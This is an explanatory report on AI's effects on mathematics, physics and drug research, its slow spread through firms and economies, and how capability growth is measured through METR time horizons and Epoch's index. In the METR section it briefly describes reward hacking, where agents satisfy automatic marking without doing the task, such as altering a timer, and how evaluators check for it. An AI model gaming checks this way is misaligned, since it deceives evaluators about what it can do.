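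OpenAI's October release included a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. But Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for years and is married to Aaronson, found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but expected some to follow once people had absorbed the ideas.

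MRI scans once required patients to lie still in a metal tube for half an hour or more. In the mid-2000s, researchers worked out how to rebuild an image from far fewer measurements, a technique called compressed sensing, and scans became much shorter. The researchers had to ask the right question as well as answer it, and in the *Nautilus* article *From Solving to "Digesting"*, a mathematician doubts that current AI would have known to ask it.

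The mathematician Tao (2026) worries that AI is using up good open problems faster than mathematicians can replace them. Anyone can invent a question, such as asking for a very distant digit of pi, but answering most questions teaches nobody anything. Tao compares this to a country that is short of drinking water while surrounded by the sea. At the pace of the last six months, the other 68 problems in djbinder's top 100 would be solved in about a year. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies risked closing lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. If they are right, the speed-up may be partly a one-time gain from solving problems that earlier generations left behind.

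### Theoretical physics

AI can already do many of the calculations that theoretical physicists do. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for 50 unpublished problems from current research, most of which a leading specialist could solve in about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and programming tools, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3. Without internet access it still got 92%, so it seems to have memorised much of the literature. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 54% with internet access. After the final runs, the researchers found that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so they accepted answers using any convention the agents had chosen.

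In one problem, an agent had to calculate a quantity that describes when information starts to come out of a kind of black hole. It had to find a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, adapt the equations to four, and solve them numerically without failing at points where they break down. The problem took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so Chandra and colleagues asked for a number that was hard to guess and compared it with the known answer.

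The experts picked problems with one checkable answer and kept their important open problems for their own publications, which also limits what the test can show. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist must build theories and ask good questions of them before turning those questions into calculations. In October they wrote that agents had not yet led a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

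Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, found lower scores on a test that marks more of the reasoning. Models had to work out what would follow if the conditions in known theories were changed. Without tools, the best of five models solved 74% of the problems and the worst 19%. Tools helped four of the models, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. Some low scores on physics tests are due to faulty marking, however. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found such faults when they had experts re-grade the leading benchmarks, and concluded that models were close to the top score on several of them.

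### Drug discovery

In drug research, answers have to be tested in the physical world, which can take years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein called TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule that blocks it. Feng Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. Results from a mid-stage trial appeared in June 2025, about four years after the company picked the candidate.

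In the trial, which Zuojun Xu and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine*, 71 patients received one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the trial was mainly a test of safety, each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. Only a larger and longer trial can establish whether the drug works, and AI cannot shorten the time that patients spend in treatment.

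### Why fields differ

How much AI speeds up a research project depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is testing. Suppose a drug takes three years to design and nine years to test. If AI makes the design ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 9.3, a saving of about 22%. With the same speedup, a theorem that takes three years to find and a few days to check would take less than four months.

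Fast checking also lets an AI system make many attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems for which a computer program can test any proposed solution. One asks for a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which every two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Such a grid is very hard to find, but a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, so an agent can quickly rule out thousands of failed attempts. Checking each attempt takes much longer when people have to do it. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes how 30 mathematicians gathered at Harvard in June 2026 to grade AI proofs for a project called First Proof, which gave passing grades on seven of ten problems.

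Suspected software flaws, like results in mathematics, are often easy to check, because a researcher can run the program to confirm them. METR found that reports of software flaws rose sharply in 2026, but reports of more serious flaws rose less, and reports of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose much less. Part of the gap may be because programmers fixed flaws before anyone could exploit them. But it also suggests that the number of discoveries can grow faster than their importance, even where checking is easy.

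How much AI speeds up a field also depends on the data available. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from an archive of structures that laboratories had measured since the 1970s. AI could use this archive quickly, but scientists had taken decades to build it. Many areas of biology and materials science have no comparable archive.

In laboratory science, AI may help most by choosing better experiments. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials eventually wins approval. If AI raised that to one in five, companies would need half as many trial programmes for each approved drug, even if no single trial got shorter. Finding out whether AI has this effect will take years of completed trials, so evidence from drug research will arrive much later than evidence from mathematics.

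### Does AI widen or narrow what scientists study?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) used 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences to compare scientists who used AI in their research with those who did not. The AI users published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. The researchers measured breadth by placing papers on a map, with similar topics close together, and calculating the area that a group of papers covered. Research that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller area, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. The researchers think AI draws scientists towards areas that are already rich in data.

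AI probably explains less of the gains to individuals than it seems to, because ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may be more likely to adopt it. The narrowing of research topics is modest, but it affects science as a whole, which is what matters for growth. If everyone moves to the same data-rich topics, researchers will find fewer of the unexpected ideas that open new fields.

Results for individual papers look more favourable. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were more likely to combine existing knowledge in new ways and to study new things, and that they drew more citations in both the short and long run. The benefits depended on how scientists used AI, and papers that adapted it creatively to problems in their own field stood out for their citations and the novelty of what they studied.

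The two studies do not necessarily conflict. A thousand biologists could each apply a new model to protein structures and write an original paper, while fewer people study organisms with little existing data.

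## How quickly do AI's gains reach firms and whole economies?

AI has helped some workers within months of a new model's release, but most firms report little gain so far, and its effect on whole economies is still hard to measure. One reason is that diffusion, the spread of the technology into actual use, is slower than improvement in capability, meaning what models can do. Capability jumps on the day a developer releases a better model, but people then have to buy it, learn what it is good for and change how they work.

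AI's effect on output depends on how much it raises productivity in each task and how widely workers use it. Suppose that AI makes workers 30% more productive at the tasks they use it for, and that they use it for a tenth of all tasks. Output then rises by roughly 3%. A better model that raised the gain to 60% would bring this to about 6%, and so would using the old model for twice as many tasks.

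People have taken up AI quickly by historical standards, though this does not guarantee that its gains will come quickly. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that electricity took more than 30 years to reach American farm households after it reached cities, and that personal computers took about 20 years to reach most homes. AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. It runs on phones and computers that people already own, and anyone who can type can use it.

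### Why productivity can fall before it rises

The best-known precedent is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's companies opened power stations in London and New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920. The big gains came only with the redesigned factories described earlier, and David stressed that owners had good reason to put off rebuilding, because a steam-driven factory that still worked was too valuable to scrap. The new designs therefore spread first in growing industries that were building new plants anyway. Manufacturing productivity growth then sped up sharply in the 1920s, and about half of the acceleration was statistically associated with the spread of electric motors.

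Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* how such a delay can distort the statistics. Statisticians record an investment when a firm buys a machine, but when it redesigns its work, cleans up its data or retrains its staff, they mostly record only the hours people spent. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing to work out how to use AI. In the third year they return to production, and everyone produces 15% more than before.

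| Year | Workers producing | Workers redesigning | Measured output | Output if the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 115 |

The firm employs 100 people throughout, so its measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year and rises by 28% in the third. On a graph this looks roughly like a J. The workers never produced less in total, and the true rise was 15%. Official figures therefore understate growth at first and overstate it later. In a whole economy, dips at firms that are just starting can also hide the early firms' gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment in computer hardware and software would put American productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official level.

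Some evidence suggests that firms' productivity dips after they adopt AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) cites a study of American census data by McElheran and colleagues, who found a fall of 2%. But a dip looks the same at first whether or not a gain follows, so people can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing result. Productivity may also barely change simply because firms use AI very little.

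### How many people and firms use AI

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of Americans surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work, while only about 18% of firms at the time said they used AI at all. Part of the gap exists because most firms are tiny and large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI employed 32% of workers. Some people probably also use AI without their employer's knowledge.

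The Census Bureau asks American businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any part of their work. The share that had rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the survey ending on 1 November 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 2026). Willison (*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026) averaged six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. The Bureau has changed the question's wording twice. In late 2025 it broadened the question from producing goods or services to any business function, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable. In October 2026, after an order from President Trump, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6%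 to 13.9% (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*), so the latest figures may slightly understate use.

A British government survey based on 3,503 telephone interviews found that 32% of businesses were using AI in early 2026, double the share a year earlier. But ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026) reports that only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations.

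Other counts are much higher because they cover different firms. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of American businesses in its data paid for AI in September 2026. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares this with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use, and notes that over a third of those respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of small firms that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI, but only 18% of the users had fully built it into their core operations.

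Almost everywhere it has been measured, firms' use of AI is shallow. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. With use this shallow, most firms would have seen little gain even if the models were excellent.

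Use is getting deeper, though. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version companies buy for their staff. The amount of text it generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Text generated for firms that were already customers in June 2025 grew almost fourfold, which accounts for about half the total growth. Growth sped up in early 2026 for all firms, whenever they had joined. If firms needed time to learn, the older customers should have sped up first, so a general improvement in the product is a likelier cause. Better capability can therefore speed up diffusion. OpenAI employed or paid all five researchers, and the amount of text a firm generates is a poor measure of the text's value to the firm.

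At the average customer firm, managers and directors made up 24% of active users, and engineers and technical staff made up 11%. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer. More than half of users asked for help with documents or technical writing. So staff in many jobs use the AI, mostly for tasks they already had.

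### The spread across countries

Anthropic's Economic Index compares countries by dividing each one's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In June 2026 Australia led with 6.40, while Brazil scored 0.96 and Haiti 0.14, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* (2026). The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026) reports that India is Claude's second-largest market but ranks 101st of 116 countries per working-age person. About 45% of Indian use involves software tasks, which suggests that few people outside the technology industry use Claude.

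Income predicts much of the pattern, and the gap may be widening. The Decoder notes that the 20 countries with the heaviest use per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48% between two successive reports. Appel and colleagues warn that if heavy use brings larger productivity gains, AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, as happened when electricity and the internal combustion engine spread. The index covers only Claude, so a country whose people mainly use ChatGPT or a free Chinese model will look further behind than it is.

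### More code, fewer products

Software is the best place to see the effects of heavy AI use in a firm, because developers leave a record of almost every step. They bundle their changes into a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that ordered them to double their output of pull requests. According to Daniel Vaughan (2026), the company announced the goal in June 2025. In April 2026 its developers were merging 2.09 times as many pull requests each as before the order. The share of changes they later had to undo did not rise.

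The company reached that point in under a year, far faster than factories adapted to electricity. But it was enthusiastic about AI from the start, and developers with a target can split the same work into more pull requests. The number of pull requests also doesn't show whether customers got more or better software.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines whether developers who write more code with AI also release more software. It uses records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each developer who adopted an AI tool was matched with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might secretly be using AI too. Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but released only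 30% more software.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this low means that they mostly have to grow together. In a simplified version with one step and equal weights, output is

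Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the code that AI helps to produce and H is the human effort that goes into finishing it. Start with both at 1, so that Y is also 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it much further unless people also do more reviewing, or need to do less.

Users may be another bottleneck. Since mid-2025 developers have put many more new apps on Apple's App Store and Google's Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need longer to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI might bring gains sooner. Similarly, other researchers found that language models tripled new book releases on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

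### Do productive firms choose AI?

Firms that use AI are usually more productive than firms that don't, but much of the difference may have existed before they adopted it. Suppose that AI users produce 10% more per worker than other firms, and that they produced 8% more before adopting AI. A simple comparison would make AI's effect look five times as large as it is.

In France, the higher productivity of firms that use AI seems mostly to reflect productive firms choosing to adopt it, except among firms that develop AI in-house (Calvino and Fontanelli, 2026, cited in Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026, *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*). The ChatGPT data fit this pattern. The median listed American company with ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for companies without it. Adopters had also accumulated more spending per employee on management,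 sales and administration by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although the link is weaker when Chatterji and colleagues exclude technology and research-heavy industries.

The exception for in-house developers suggests that firms gain more when they do some inventing of their own, which need not mean training a model. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, describes how the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant that its competitors could also buy and connected it to 200,000 pages of notes on its past software projects. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants said they saved about 90 minutes a day. Much of the work was deciding which documents the assistant should see. This is complementary innovation on a small scale, and other firms can't copy it by buying the same product.

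AI's effect on a firm's productivity also depends on the firm's technical field. Zeng and colleagues studied listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022 and found that AI raised productivity more in fields where patents already combined AI with the field's own methods. A firm in a field without good data or proven applications may gain little even if it works hard to adopt AI.

### From firms to whole economies

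Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. They may be too hopeful, but firms have at least become better at predicting their own use of AI. In 2023, American businesses overestimated how fast that use would grow over six months. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI by the middle of 2026, and just over 21% were (TechInformed 2026, citing a government paper).

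Most estimates for whole economies start by multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the gain on that work. In his cautious estimate, Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14.4%, which gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. A new analysis for the British Chambers of Commerce has a moderate scenario with a 35% gain on 4% of tasks and a high one with a 57% gain on 12%. Multiplying these gives 1.4% and 6.8%, but the published effects on GDP by the end of 2031 are larger, at about 2% and more than 10%. The difference is roughly what standard growth models predict if firms also invest more as they become more productive.

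Economists working with Anthropic have published an even wider range for the United States. In their modest scenario, AI can help with a fifth of the economy's tasks by 2030, but people use it only a fifth of the times they could, and GDP is 1.6% higher than without AI. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3% higher. In the extreme scenario, AI automates about half of all cognitive work and GDP is 32.4% higher, but unemployment reaches 11.9%. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model, Published Days Apart* (2026) notes that the economists present these as scenarios rather than forecasts. Anthropic also researched the two British scenarios and has an interest in high estimates. The larger problem is that the estimates depend almost entirely on how much work AI takes over, which none of these models predicts.

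National productivity statistics cannot yet show whether AI is having the effect the executives expect, a little under half a percentage point of extra growth a year. American labour productivity grew by about 2.7% a year from 2000 to 2007 and by only about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That slowdown, which came before generative AI existed, was more than twice the size of the expected effect. Telling the effect from ordinary variation would take several more years of data and a comparison of industries that use AI heavily with those that don't.

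The evidence on young workers' jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly dropped. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. Firms may therefore be hiring less rather than dismissing staff, but a generally weak job market for young workers would produce some of the same pattern.

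### Can AI do some of the adapting?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects of AI would take decades. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant. They distinguished inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adopting those products, and argued that adoption is limited by how quickly people, organisations and laws can change. They expected it to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples was a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

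Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones, but still think that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. The surveys of firms support that view so far, since use has spread much faster than deep reorganisation.

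The main counterargument, raised earlier, is that AI can do part of the inventing that electricity left to people. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with a version of this argument, that AI might now work out how to apply itself, as skilled workers did for earlier technologies. An agent can already write the software that connects two old systems or convert a company's records into a usable format. If agents in the earlier example halve the number of workers needed for the redesign and finish it in one year instead of two, measured output dips to 95 rather than 90, and the jump to 115 comes a year sooner.

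People seem willing to hand over whole tasks to AI. Anthropic (2026) found that the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in its ordinary chat products but a single human prompt in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Reorganising a department around agents is harder, because someone has to decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, which staff will change jobs and what the agent may see. KPMG's consultants, for example, had to choose the documents themselves.

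The software data offer a rough test of whether better tools remove the human bottlenecks. If they did, releases should have caught up with commits as the tools improved. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, while the full set of tools raised them by 180% and 30%. The gain in releases fell from over a quarter of the gain in commits to a sixth, so the agents available up to early 2026 had not removed the bottlenecks. Later agents may review code better, and code is easier to check than most office work.

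New firms may also shorten the lag, because they have no old routines to replace. Chatterji and colleagues cite Kim and Koning's finding that start-ups built around AI are smaller and have fewer layers of management than comparable firms. Similarly, growing industries with new plants were the first to electrify. If this happens again, AI's gains will arrive partly through new firms taking customers from old ones, which could be faster than reforming the old firms but harder on their workers.

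## How fast are AI capabilities improving?

The length of software task that the best AI models can complete has doubled every three to seven months, depending on which years and test tasks researchers include. On the messier work that AI companies give their own agents, the models have also improved quickly but succeed reliably only at much shorter tasks. Most work in firms is messy in this way, which is another reason better test results take time to show up in productivity.

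Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. A graph of these scores would show progress almost stopping after 2023, but only because the models had few questions left to get right. Researchers then write a harder test, but nobody can tell how many points on the old test a point on the new one is worth.

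### From human hours to a time horizon

METR gets round this problem by measuring every task in the same unit, the time it takes a person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.
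2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people had. A program marks the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that predicts a high chance of success on short tasks and a low one on long tasks.
4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

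The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. In late 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a k of about 0.6, which is a very gentle slope. On the same curve, the model would complete about 43% of eight-hour tasks and 92% of four-minute tasks, and it would reach 95% only on tasks shorter than two minutes.

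Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that readers can learn nothing about reliability from a graph built on it. The Opus 4.5 figures show why the choice of threshold matters. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It defends the 50% horizon as a measure of pace because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

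A two-hour time horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time, on average, on tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their chance of success also varies widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times start each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project would usually need less time.

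### Doubling times

METR reported in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and by early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was just under an hour.

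In January 2026 METR revised the test. It enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, and corrected or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly marked or easy to cheat on. The long-run doubling time barely moved, but the recent trend became steeper. A quantity that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year, which gives these rates:

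| Models included | Task set | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | original or revised | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | revised | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | original | 109 days (3.6 months) | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | revised | 89 days | 17 times |

These differences compound. A one-hour horizon grows to about 13 hours after two years if it doubles every 196 days, and to about 48 hours if it doubles every 131 days.

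Some of the gap between the rows comes from faster progress in recent years, and some from the choice of tasks. On the revised set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes make the trend line steeper, even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Its margin of error for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, or growth of 5 to 11 times a year.

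METR updated its measurements again on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth on tasks that software can mark and weaker results on tasks that need judgment.

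### Why the top of the scale is uncertain

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. When METR added an early version of the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

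Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many good programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January set and used estimates for the rest.

Models also sometimes satisfy the marking program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent told to make a program faster might, for example, alter the timer. METR looks for such cases with AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious runs and change the marks if needed. This makes the results more trustworthy, but it brings human judgment into a test whose main attraction is automatic marking. Near the top of the scale, one task can shift the estimate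 by several hours, so a disagreement over whether a single success was legitimate could matter a great deal.

### Are the tasks and the people representative?

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and doubts that the test shows much of substance. Witkin first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR acknowledges. All of them can be scored automatically, none involves working with other agents, few penalize a single mistake, and little changes while the agent works. METR scored the longer tasks in its original set for "messiness", using 16 features of this sort, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, but the result covers models released by early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

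A second complaint is that models may have seen some of the solutions in training and memorised them. Of the 170 original tasks, 97 came from a collection called HCAST, and about a third of that collection has solutions that anyone can find online. Witkin could trace 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in METR's test. Eleven of those groups had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Memorised answers would raise some scores and not others, which makes the pattern of success harder to interpret.

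Witkin's most serious criticism concerns METR's measurements of how long people take to complete tasks. METR had 286 successful attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, and found most of its testers through its employees' professional networks. Such a small, selective sample cannot represent all programmers. METR also paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, so slow workers earned more, although it offered bonuses for finishing quickly.

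Errors in the human task times distort the level of the time horizon more than its growth. If the testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time would be wrong if the error changed with the length of the task, which is quite possible because METR timed people on most of the short tasks but relied on estimates for most of the long ones. Recent models' scores depend mainly on the long tasks. The original trend of doubling every seven months, which spans six years and horizons from seconds to almost an hour, is therefore better supported than any claim about the past year.

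### Capabilities indices

A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, much as an IQ score combines results on many puzzles. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains how it works. Epoch assumes that model m's score on benchmark b follows the equation

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

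C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On a benchmark with α equal to 1, a model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty. A model that scores 88% is two units above that difficulty, and one that scores 27% is one unit below, so the two models are three units apart. With many models and overlapping benchmarks, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit the scores. A model doesn't have to take every test, so Epoch can compare models released years apart.

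Epoch estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or about a 7-fold increase in the horizon each year, and 16.4 points would be an almost 10-fold increase. These rates are close to the ones METR measured directly for recent years.

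The trend also depends on which models are included. METR estimated that Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). That estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that with public models alone, one could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and an unchanged rate otherwise. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew the graph in several ways and found that the data fit both a jump and a moderate acceleration afterwards, to about 1.6 times the earlier rate. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain.

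### Does capability have a natural scale?

To tell whether AI is speeding up, we need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but that doesn't make them 50% better. Similarly, benchmarks can rank models without showing how far apart they are.

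The ECI is less precise than it looks, because the distances between its scores depend on the equation used to calculate them. On a benchmark with a slope (α) of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 73% to 88% each count as one unit. Those gains are equal only because Epoch chose the logistic curve. Other curves fit the scores about as well but space the models differently, and if each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the data would determine only the models' ranking. The units are also arbitrary. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch changed the scale.

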